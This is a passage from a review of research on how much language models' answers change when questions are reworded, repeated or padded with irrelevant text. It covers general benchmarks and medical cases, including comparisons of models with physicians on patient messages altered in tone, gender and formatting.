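The option with the highest score is then the model's answer. Under ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the second model scored 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag. Another comparison paired English models with Spanish ones trained on a translation of the same text, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their gaps on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, fell from between 2.7 and 3.8 points to about half a point under ParaEval.

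If the correct answer is given its most probable phrasing, the wrong options should be too. Doing this for only the correct answer can never lower accuracy, and it raised the smallest English model's score on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. Doing it for only the wrong options lowered the score by about 12 points. When every option had its most probable phrasing, the same model's HellaSwag score fell from 44.4% to 41.3%, probably because awkwardly worded wrong options had made the original test easier.

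The argument depends on the assumption that a translated text teaches a model the same facts as the original. The English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on a written-answer version of ARC-Easy, which supports this assumption. However, ParaEval tests whether a model can recognise the right answer in at least one phrasing, so it discards the variation that a stability test measures.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

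Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After a rewording, 10 of its right answers become wrong and 10 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 20 answers have flipped. The change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, so as many as 80 answers could flip in this example, 40 in each direction, without changing accuracy.

Faghih and colleagues found something similar when they reworded the actual questions. They tested 13 models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and nine open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the answer to the original wording with the most common answer across wordings. The table applies their flip rates for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to all the questions in each set. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school maths problems and MATH-500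 contains harder ones.

| Question set | Accuracy on original wording | Right to wrong, share of all questions | Wrong to right, share of all questions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% | +0.1 points |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 4.4% | 3.2% | −1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | −0.4 points |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −3.5 points |

On SimpleQA, nearly 9% of the answers moved between right and wrong, yet accuracy barely changed. The published mismatch rate for that set is 13.9% because it also counts moves between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA was the most extreme case. It scored 16.9% both times, although the label on its answer changed for 23.1% of questions. Language models graded the factual answers, so rigid answer matching can't explain these changes.

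Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the flips on GSM8K, but they are a bigger problem for worst-case scores, where a single one can make the whole question count as wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94% to 70% when it had to answer every wording of a question correctly. But the human checkers disagreed with the team's filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If those disagreements mark faulty paraphrases spread at random, about half the questions have at least one.

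Faulty paraphrases could also explain why GPT-4.1 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had similar average losses on GSM8K across all wordings (4.3 and 4.4 points), although one would expect the stronger model to cope better. But they probably don't explain the whole gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy, since a substantial gap remained under the stricter GPT-5 filter. The flips in the table are less affected, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the most common answer.

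Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoided the paraphrase problem by leaving each question exactly as it was and putting irrelevant text in front of it. The text was a string of made-up words, 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers collected 20 answers to each question without the text and 20 with it, using ten different strings. They calculated instability as follows:

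instability = average over all questions of |accuracy with the text − accuracy without it|

The formula takes the absolute value before averaging, so gains and losses can't cancel. Sampling noise also raises the result, so the team estimated by how much, drawing both groups of answers from the no-text condition, and subtracted that amount. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column is the average loss of accuracy among the worst-affected tenth of questions, also with sampling noise subtracted.

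| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
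| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on a typical question in the worst-affected tenth dropped by about 20 points. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Badly written questions are an unlikely cause, because ratings of ambiguity did not predict which questions would change, and the changes in one model did not correlate with those in another.

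More natural text had effects similar to those of made-up words, which are unusual in prompts. GPT-5.4 was least stable when it had already answered 20 unrelated questions in the same conversation. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures probably overstate how unstable the same models are when they reason at length.

*Flaw or Artifact?* is right that better scoring removes most of the large swings in average accuracy and many of the changes in model rankings. But a model's average accuracy can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change, and the paper's own hand-graded sample suggests that this happens. Average accuracy may be enough for choosing between two models, but someone who asks one question needs to know how often the answer to that question would change. Kamal and colleagues found that prompts affected answers on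 all six of their datasets, though less for factual questions than for questions about beliefs.

### Recent models on easy questions

The newest models also get every version of a question right less often than their average accuracy would suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. A variant can have a different correct answer from the original, so the test measures whether a model is right each time, not whether its answer stays the same.

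The researchers asked a model each question six times. They then calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be right, and multiplied these chances across the four questions in a family. This criterion is harsh. A single wrong answer in six lowers a question's score from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries leave out the wrong answer.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Expected for a family if variants fail independently | All 16 tries in a family |
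|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

These five models average 96.9% on a single try and 85.8% when all 16 tries must succeed. Roughly 9 points of that 11-point drop would occur even if the models always repeated their answers. Such a model, if it got 96.9% of questions right, would get four unrelated questions all right about 88% of the time (0.969⁴ ≈ 0.88).

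Failing one question in a family had little bearing on whether a model failed the others, even though the four are near-copies and a model that lacks a skill should fail them together. If models did fail them together, their scores for whole families would be close to their scores for single questions. The whole-family scores in the last column are only two or three points above those in the column before it, which assume that failures are independent. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

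Small changes to a question clearly matter, but some of them make it harder for almost every model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That looks more like a difference in difficulty than an arbitrary reaction to wording. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions that a model failed on some identical tries but not others, and the other half came from questions that it failed all six times.

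Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often a position, a direction or the number of objects. The nine best models got all 16 tries right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with images. Text-only scores are the better guide for written medical cases and survey questions, though none of the questions tested involved medical judgement.

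The scores also don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original or a variant only if at least one model in a panel of earlier systems had failed it. People made mistakes too. On the original questions in the final set, a person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time. Nobody asked the same people to solve the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

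### What happens inside the model

A test based only on answers can show that a flip occurred but not which parts of the question lost or gained influence. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tried to trace this in 50 open-weight models. They divided a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, which they call interactions. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. The researchers masked words in every possible combination and recorded the score each time. For two words, the calculation is:

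interaction = score with both words − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

The interaction between two words is the part of the score that depends on both being present. Interactions among larger groups of words are calculated with the same pattern of additions and subtractions. To measure prompt sensitivity, the team compared each important interaction under two templates and divided the difference by the interaction's average size across the two. The result is 0 if the interaction doesn't change and 2 if it reverses direction.

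One example asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template switched the model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that identified the right answer no longer supported it.

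Across the dataset, about half of the important interactions reversed direction when the answer changed. Even when the answer stayed the same, most either reversed or changed in size by more than a factor of two. An unchanged answer may therefore be more fragile than it appears. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method can divide any function's output into such interactions, even if the function doesn't work by combining those words.

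Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example replies
- more parameters
- a dense design, in which the whole network processes every token, as opposed to a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its parts
- worked examples in the prompt

All four mainly stabilized interactions between small numbers of words, which were already the most stable. They had little effect on interactions between larger numbers of words, which changed the most.

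The finding on fine-tuning conflicts with what Zhang and colleagues saw when they followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's accuracy only modestly but made it substantially more sensitive to irrelevant text. Similarly, the instability score was 6.3 for the finished Qwen3.5-9B and 3.7 for the version before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how long irrelevant passages affect correctness, while the other team measured how small template changes affect internal contributions. Fine-tuning might well make models less sensitive to template changes but more sensitive to irrelevant passages, so it isn't safe to call it a general remedy.

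### What reduces the flips

Letting a model reason before it answers often helps. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Kelly and colleagues found that raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for whole families from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

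Reasoning helps less with facts that a model only partly remembers. Faghih and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. A model can recheck a calculation by working through it again, but more reasoning may not help it recall an obscure date.

Another approach is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This makes the result less dependent on any one wording, but generally did not make it more accurate. Among the 13 models, the accuracy of the most common answer was usually within a few points of accuracy on the original wording, and more often below it than above.

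Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, which the researchers interpret as recovering knowledge that the original wording had not brought out. However, those six models also declined to answer less often, and five of them gained many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which is a poor result wherever a wrong answer is worse than none. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers. The experiment did not test whether the answers became more stable.

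Training could in principle remove the need for such workarounds, but it can also reduce accuracy, as it did for one version of BERT-base that Elazar and colleagues retrained. The choice of training text may also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Olmo-3-7B that were trained further from the same starting point on different text. Text rich in maths and code barely changed instability, which went from 5.0 to 5.2 points, while question-and-answer text raised it to 6.5. Both versions gained about 18 to 20 points of accuracy, so a developer who tracked only the benchmark score would have had little reason to prefer either.

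## Repeating and rewording the same medical case

When researchers send a model the same medical case several times, the share of cases that get the same answer every time ranges from 32% in one study to 98% in another. Much of this range comes from what the researchers asked for and what they counted as the same answer.

### Sending an identical prompt many times

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the largest repeat-query experiment in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They take two terms from the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical software. Repeatability is agreement between results obtained under identical conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. To measure repeatability, they compare 100 answers to one prompt. To measure reproducibility, they compare the answers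 to five prompts that differ in meaning as well as wording, because each requests a different way of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses first or updating probabilities as evidence comes in.

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B at a temperature of 0.5 on 518 US licensing exam questions, with the answer options removed, and on the cases of 90 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illnesses doctors had been unable to diagnose. The models produced 912,000 answers.

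There are two scores for repeatability. The semantic score turns each answer into an embedding and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

semantic repeatability = (average cosine similarity + 1) ÷ 2

The internal score uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and highest when every permitted candidate is equally likely:

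internal repeatability = 1 − average entropy ÷ highest possible entropy

Neither score measures how often the diagnosis changes. Two long answers can have similar embeddings and still name different diseases. The entropy is averaged over the whole answer, so several hundred predictable words could outweigh high uncertainty in the one that names the disease. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. The researchers suggest that a small model adapts less to each prompt. It may write similar, generic text whatever the prompt.

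To test whether consistent answers were more often correct, Shyr and colleagues then compared GPT-4's consistency scores on exam questions it had answered correctly with its scores on those it had answered incorrectly. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between the two groups. For the fifth, which told the model to reason from symptoms, signs and laboratory associations, internal repeatability was higher when the diagnosis was correct. Reproducibility had no significant relationship with accuracy.

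This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nobody graded the 100 new answers. The labels of right and wrong came from an earlier study in which physicians graded GPT-4's answers to the same questions. A question that GPT-4 gets right 60% of the time would still have a single label, either right or wrong. The finding also covers only one model and exam questions.

### Why repeat rates range from 32% to 98%

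Consistent answers are easier to count with multiple-choice questions. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the January 2025 versions of five models on 203 questions, asking each question five times.

| Model | Correct answers | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
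| ChatGPT-o1 | 84.0% | 98.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 68.5% | 95.6% |

Here too, a model's consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini-1.5-Pro was wrong 31.5% of the time but varied its answer on only 4.4% of the questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer five times on at least 27% of them. Comparing answers from different models was a much better check than asking the same model again. When more than 90% of the 25 answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% when only 50% to 60% agreed. Each model nearly always repeated itself, so most of the disagreement must have been between models.

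Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 362 consecutive patients from an international webinar series in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients*. A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Different users submitted each case, three times in all, and the three responses were entirely consistent for 32% of the patients.

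Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies and contrasted this figure with 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on head and neck cancer, though the title of the study they cite for the 100% refers to Claude 3. They suggest that stability varies substantially between model architectures. However, the original abstract describes the other 68% of breast cancer cases as having "variable content and formatting". If two responses counted as inconsistent just because their layout differed, the 32% is not comparable with a count of matching letters. Liao and colleagues add that the responses were not necessarily incorrect but often left out details of the patient's care.

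Consistency rates depend on the task as well as the definition. A board question has five possible answers, whereas a treatment plan may cover surgery, several drugs, radiotherapy, genetic testing and follow-up. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and each part independently stays the same across all the responses 96% of the time, which is about the gastroenterology rate. The whole plan would then stay the same only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), or 35% if the rate per part were 90%. Longer answers could therefore explain much of the gap, even if single decisions are equally stable in both tasks. The difference in the number of attempts would narrow the gap, because three responses have fewer chances to disagree than five.

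The remainder could be due to formatting, the older model or real changes in treatment advice, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes. Most studies in this literature have the same limitation. Of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, nine repeated their queries, three fully reported settings such as temperature, and only four distinguished minor disagreements from clinically significant ones.

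Newer benchmarks distinguish more carefully between correctness and consistency. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about electronic health records, reports both the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt and the share on which it gives the same verdict every time, correct or not. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) examines repeated runs of clinical agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. It concludes that a single run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

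### Rewording exam questions

The rewording test by Alkaeed and colleagues used 16 models with at most 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and several versions of Qwen. The results have no sampling noise, because the models chose an option directly without writing a reply. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the question set. Worst-case instability (WCI), the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others, ranged from 15% to 37%.

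Seven of the general models have a medical counterpart of the same family and size, made by further training on medical text. The table compares each pair on MedQA, the harder of the two question sets. In cells with two figures, the first is for the general model.

| Models | Accuracy on original wording | Difference in flip rate, medical minus general | WCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and MedQwen2.5-1.5B | 29%, 29% | +2.6 points | 15%, 20% |
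| Qwen2.5-3B and MedQwen2.5-3B | 40%, 40% | +0.3 | 36%, 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and MedQwen2.5-7B | 49%, 52% | +5.2 | 18%, 32% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 56%, 72% | +3.9 | 32%, 37% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B and MedLLaMA3.2-3B | 54%, 55% | +2.1 | 33%, 32% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B and MedLLaMA3-8B | 66%, 51% | +3.8 | 26%, 29% |
| Mistral-7B and BioMistral-7B | 38%, 36% | −0.4 | 27%, 28% |

The medical model flipped more often in six of the seven pairs, but only the difference for Qwen2.5-7B was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for the number of tests. On DiagnosisQA, the medical model flipped less often in four pairs, and none of the differences was significant. Medical training did not reliably make the models more stable, even where it greatly improved accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-8B.

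A low WCI can reflect poor accuracy rather than consistency. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the lowest WCI in the table, but it answered 29% of the questions correctly when guessing would give 20%. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, has the highest. Because WCI ignores switches between wrong answers, a weak model has fewer questions that can count as unstable.

Reframing the question was among the most disruptive kinds of rewording on both sets, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones changed many answers on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice generally changed fewer answers. Sensitivity to framing and everyday wording is a problem for real use, because patients write in everyday language and two doctors will rarely frame a question alike. But everyday terms are often less precise than clinical ones, so some of the answers that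 changed with everyday wording may reflect a loss of meaning that the single clinician who checked the rewordings missed.

A model's confidence was a poor guide to its stability. Models that changed their answers more often did not reliably show larger swings in confidence. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 90% confidence on MedQA but answered only 40% of the questions correctly. Across the 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA.

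These correlations use one average per model, so they cannot show whether the questions a model answers with low confidence are the ones that flip. This seems likely, since a small change could reverse a near tie between two options. A hospital that wanted to send doubtful cases to a doctor would need to compare confidence and flips question by question within a single model.

The main results come from compressed models that store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which lets them run on cheaper machines. The team reran the eight largest matched models at 16 bits to measure the effect of compression. On DiagnosisQA, compression raised WCI for seven of the eight, and by about 4.5 points on average across all eight. LLaMA3.1-8B was among the most affected, with its flip rate rising from 3% to 7% and its WCI from 12% to 20%. On MedQA, WCI rose by about one point on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's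 WCI fell by seven points.

Each set has about 100 questions, so a one-point difference is about one question, and most of these shifts mean little. The researchers conclude that compression largely preserves stability. That seems fair for the group as a whole, but the compressed LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answers about twice as often as the original.

### Real patients and the order of their test results

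There is evidence from as early as the models of 2023 that the framing of a question matters. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the hospital records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The stability tests gave three 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and its relatives OASST and WizardLM, all the information for a case at once.

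The standard prompt asked for the "final diagnosis". When the researchers asked for the "main diagnosis" instead, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 7.0 points, for Llama 2 Chat on diverticulitis, to a loss of 10.6 points, for WizardLM on cholecystitis. With "primary diagnosis", it ranged from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 5.2. Each patient had one obvious reason for being in hospital, so these terms should all refer to the same diagnosis, though a doctor might argue that "final" and "primary" are not exact synonyms.

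The team also changed the order of the record's sections without changing any words. The patient's history always came first, followed by the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in each of their six possible orders. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis differed by 18.0 points between the best and worst orders. The largest gaps for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. The best order varied by disease, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis to choose the best order.

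These figures are the most extreme among several combinations of model and disease, and typical changes were smaller. They are also changes in accuracy, so the number of individual diagnoses that changed could be higher. Later work has made the findings sound more dramatic. For example, Alkaeed and colleagues credit Hager and colleagues with showing that phrasing changes the performance of clinical models by 8% to 50%. Hager and colleagues mention that range only in their discussion, as a result from research outside medicine.

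### The same slide, a different question

Rewording can also change answers about medical images. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which are thin sections of tissue viewed under a microscope. SlideChat, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 accept images, while the version of Qwen3 they tested works with text only.

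Between 8% and 23% of answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the question, but no system's accuracy changed detectably because gains and losses cancelled out, as they did on the general-knowledge questions in the previous section. When the researchers also changed the sentence that introduces the task, 25% of answers changed. SlideChat was the most stable of the four systems, yet about a quarter of its answers changed when only that introductory sentence varied. The paper does not report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same, so an unknown share of these changes may be sampling noise.

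Even if SlideChat gave the same answer to every rewording of a question, that would probably not reflect a stable reading of the tissue, and the answer might tell a pathologist nothing about the patient. In a related experiment with 1,227 questions, SlideChat answered 74.8% correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, and giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference. Its underlying language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 43.5% without the slide, so most of SlideChat's advantage seems to come from patterns it learned from similar questions in training.

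### Whether similar cases get similar reasoning

A doctor who has seen many patients with kidney disease tends to look for the same findings and rule out the same alternatives in the next one. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, a workshop paper from the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether language models do something comparable. The test goes beyond rewording because the cases are similar but not the same.

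In March 2026, Patel gave 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to five models, using three different prompts for each case. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, two versions of Claude 4.5 (Opus and Sonnet), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 then converted the 750 written explanations into graphs. The points of a graph are mostly findings and diagnoses, and the links show, for example, that a finding supports or counts against a diagnosis. Patel grouped the cases by organ system and text similarity, and scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1.

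For the same model and prompt, graphs from similar cases scored 0.475 on average and graphs from dissimilar cases 0.472. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Prompting the models to stress-test their leading diagnosis made them compare competing diagnoses in more detail, but did not make their reasoning more alike across similar cases.

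Patel's own checks show that the score is a weak measure. About 89% of its value came from the general shape of the graphs, which hardly varied, and only 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses. When Patel scored the medical content alone, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones in all 15 combinations, but the overlap was close to zero for both (0.0021 and 0.0006).

Even two graphs of the same explanation agreed poorly on content. The overlap was 0.43 when GPT-5.4 did both conversions and 0.125 when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second. A method this noisy could easily miss real similarities. The groups were also broad, so two patients in the same group may have different diseases that call for different reasoning. No doctors worked through the cases for comparison. Patel therefore claims only that the graphs contain no detectable sign of a stable approach, not that the models lack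 one.

### Models released in 2026

Rewording tests of the newest models have begun to appear, but their coverage is still incomplete. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen4-Max. It found that register, the style of language a patient uses, from formal to colloquial, did not alter the models' diagnoses. It was an equivalence study, which tests whether any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. Showing equivalence is stronger evidence of stability than failing to find a significant difference, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

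*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports the opposite, that clinical models are less accurate when a case is told in the patient's voice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote 1,000 licensing exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one shaped by worries about money and work and the other by family and tradition. Clinicians confirmed that the rewritten cases kept all the original facts. However, the patient versions were about twice as long as the originals, and three language-model judges each found that at least 79% of them added something that could affect the diagnosis or treatment. These additions, rather than the patient's voice, may have caused the drop in accuracy.

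No published study yet seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on the full range of checked rewordings that Alkaeed and colleagues used, including the reframed questions that caused small models so much trouble. The team lists testing frontier models and models that reason before answering as its next step. Reasoning could well lower the flip rates, since it made GPT-4.1 much less sensitive to irrelevant text on general questions, but the medical figures so far come from small models that answered without reasoning first.

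## Changing how patients describe themselves, with doctors as the comparison

Patients with the same symptoms can describe them differently. One exaggerates a symptom, another sounds unsure of it, and a third types everything in capitals. A stable model should give them all the same advice. Doctors may also react to how a patient writes, so a fair test has to show doctors the same altered messages as the model.

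### Nine edits to a patient's message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They used questions from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and left out conditions tied to one sex. They made nine kinds of edits. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, two made the tone uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic), and five changed only how the text was typed.

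Each model answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then labeled the replies for three decisions, namely whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral. The researchers counted how often a decision differed from the one for the original message. To account for sampling noise, they subtracted how often it differed when they sent the original again. The table shows the result in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

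| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

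Advice about managing at home changed the most under every edit, and many of the changes were towards less care. Clinicians' answers were available for only part of the data. Judged against those answers, the models wrongly told patients to stay at home about 4 percentage points more often across the edits. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved.

Under most edits, models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often towards not going. With extra spaces in the message, models made about 7% more errors for women. However, the men and women in these messages have different complaints, so the complaints, rather than gender, may explain the gap.

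The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presenting each one both as a complete description and through simulated conversations. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and by 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. These drops are nearly the same, although the researchers conclude that conversation amplifies the problem. Capital letters, typos and a swapped gender each lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 8 points, which is odd for such different edits and may mean that the original and edited runs also differed in some other way.

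### Giving doctors the same altered messages

No doctors saw the edited messages in that study, so it could not show whether they would have changed their advice too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested this by changing gender, style and format. The largest comparison so far is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B produced a total of 226,191 responses. All five models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

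Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience supplied 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. The physicians and models made the same three yes-or-no decisions as before. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took its majority answer.

GPT-4o wrote the altered versions. Each case had a version with the gender swapped and another with it removed, unless gender mattered to the case. The Reddit posts and cancer messages also had colorful and uncertain versions, because only they were in a patient's own words. The changes of tone were meant to be slight. In the example given to GPT-4o, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". A doctor could still reasonably think an emphasised symptom was more severe.

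Three physicians read each version, and the majority answer to the original was treated as correct for all versions. Some physicians must have read more than one version of the same patient message, although the paper states that no physician saw two versions of the same case. Each message had five versions, so using different physicians for each version would have required fifteen, more than the study had. Reading a message more than once could have made the physicians' answers more consistent.

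On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. When the patient wrote colorfully, GPT-4o lost 10.11 points. The physicians lost about 5 points on the same messages (calculated from the appendix). The next table shows the change in accuracy for each tone, in points, averaged over the three decisions. It compares each set of messages with its own originals because the overall baseline also includes exam cases that had no tone versions.

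| | Reddit posts, colorful | Cancer messages, colorful | Reddit posts, uncertain | Cancer messages, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −5.0 | −4.9 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −10.1 | −10.3 | −8.3 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.0 | −16.0 | −11.8 | −17.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −5.3 | +1.6 | −1.6 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.3 | −4.4 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.4 | −19.6 | −13.3 | −18.9 |

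GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen were clearly more sensitive to tone than the physicians. Llama lost about as much accuracy as the physicians did from colorful language, and more from uncertain language. MedGemma lost no more accuracy than the physicians overall, but it was the least accurate of the five models on the original cases.

Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered the physicians' scores by about 2 points. It lowered Llama's by 2.2, MedGemma's by 3.3, GPT-4o's by 3.4, Qwen's by 10.4 and DeepSeek's by 15.0. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether to see a clinician fell from 83% to about 60% under all four edits, whether GPT-4o had changed "he" to "she" or rewritten the tone. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84%. As in the earlier study, a similar drop under every edit suggests a cause common to all the altered versions. A version that GPT-4o had copied out without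 changing the gender or tone would have been a useful control.

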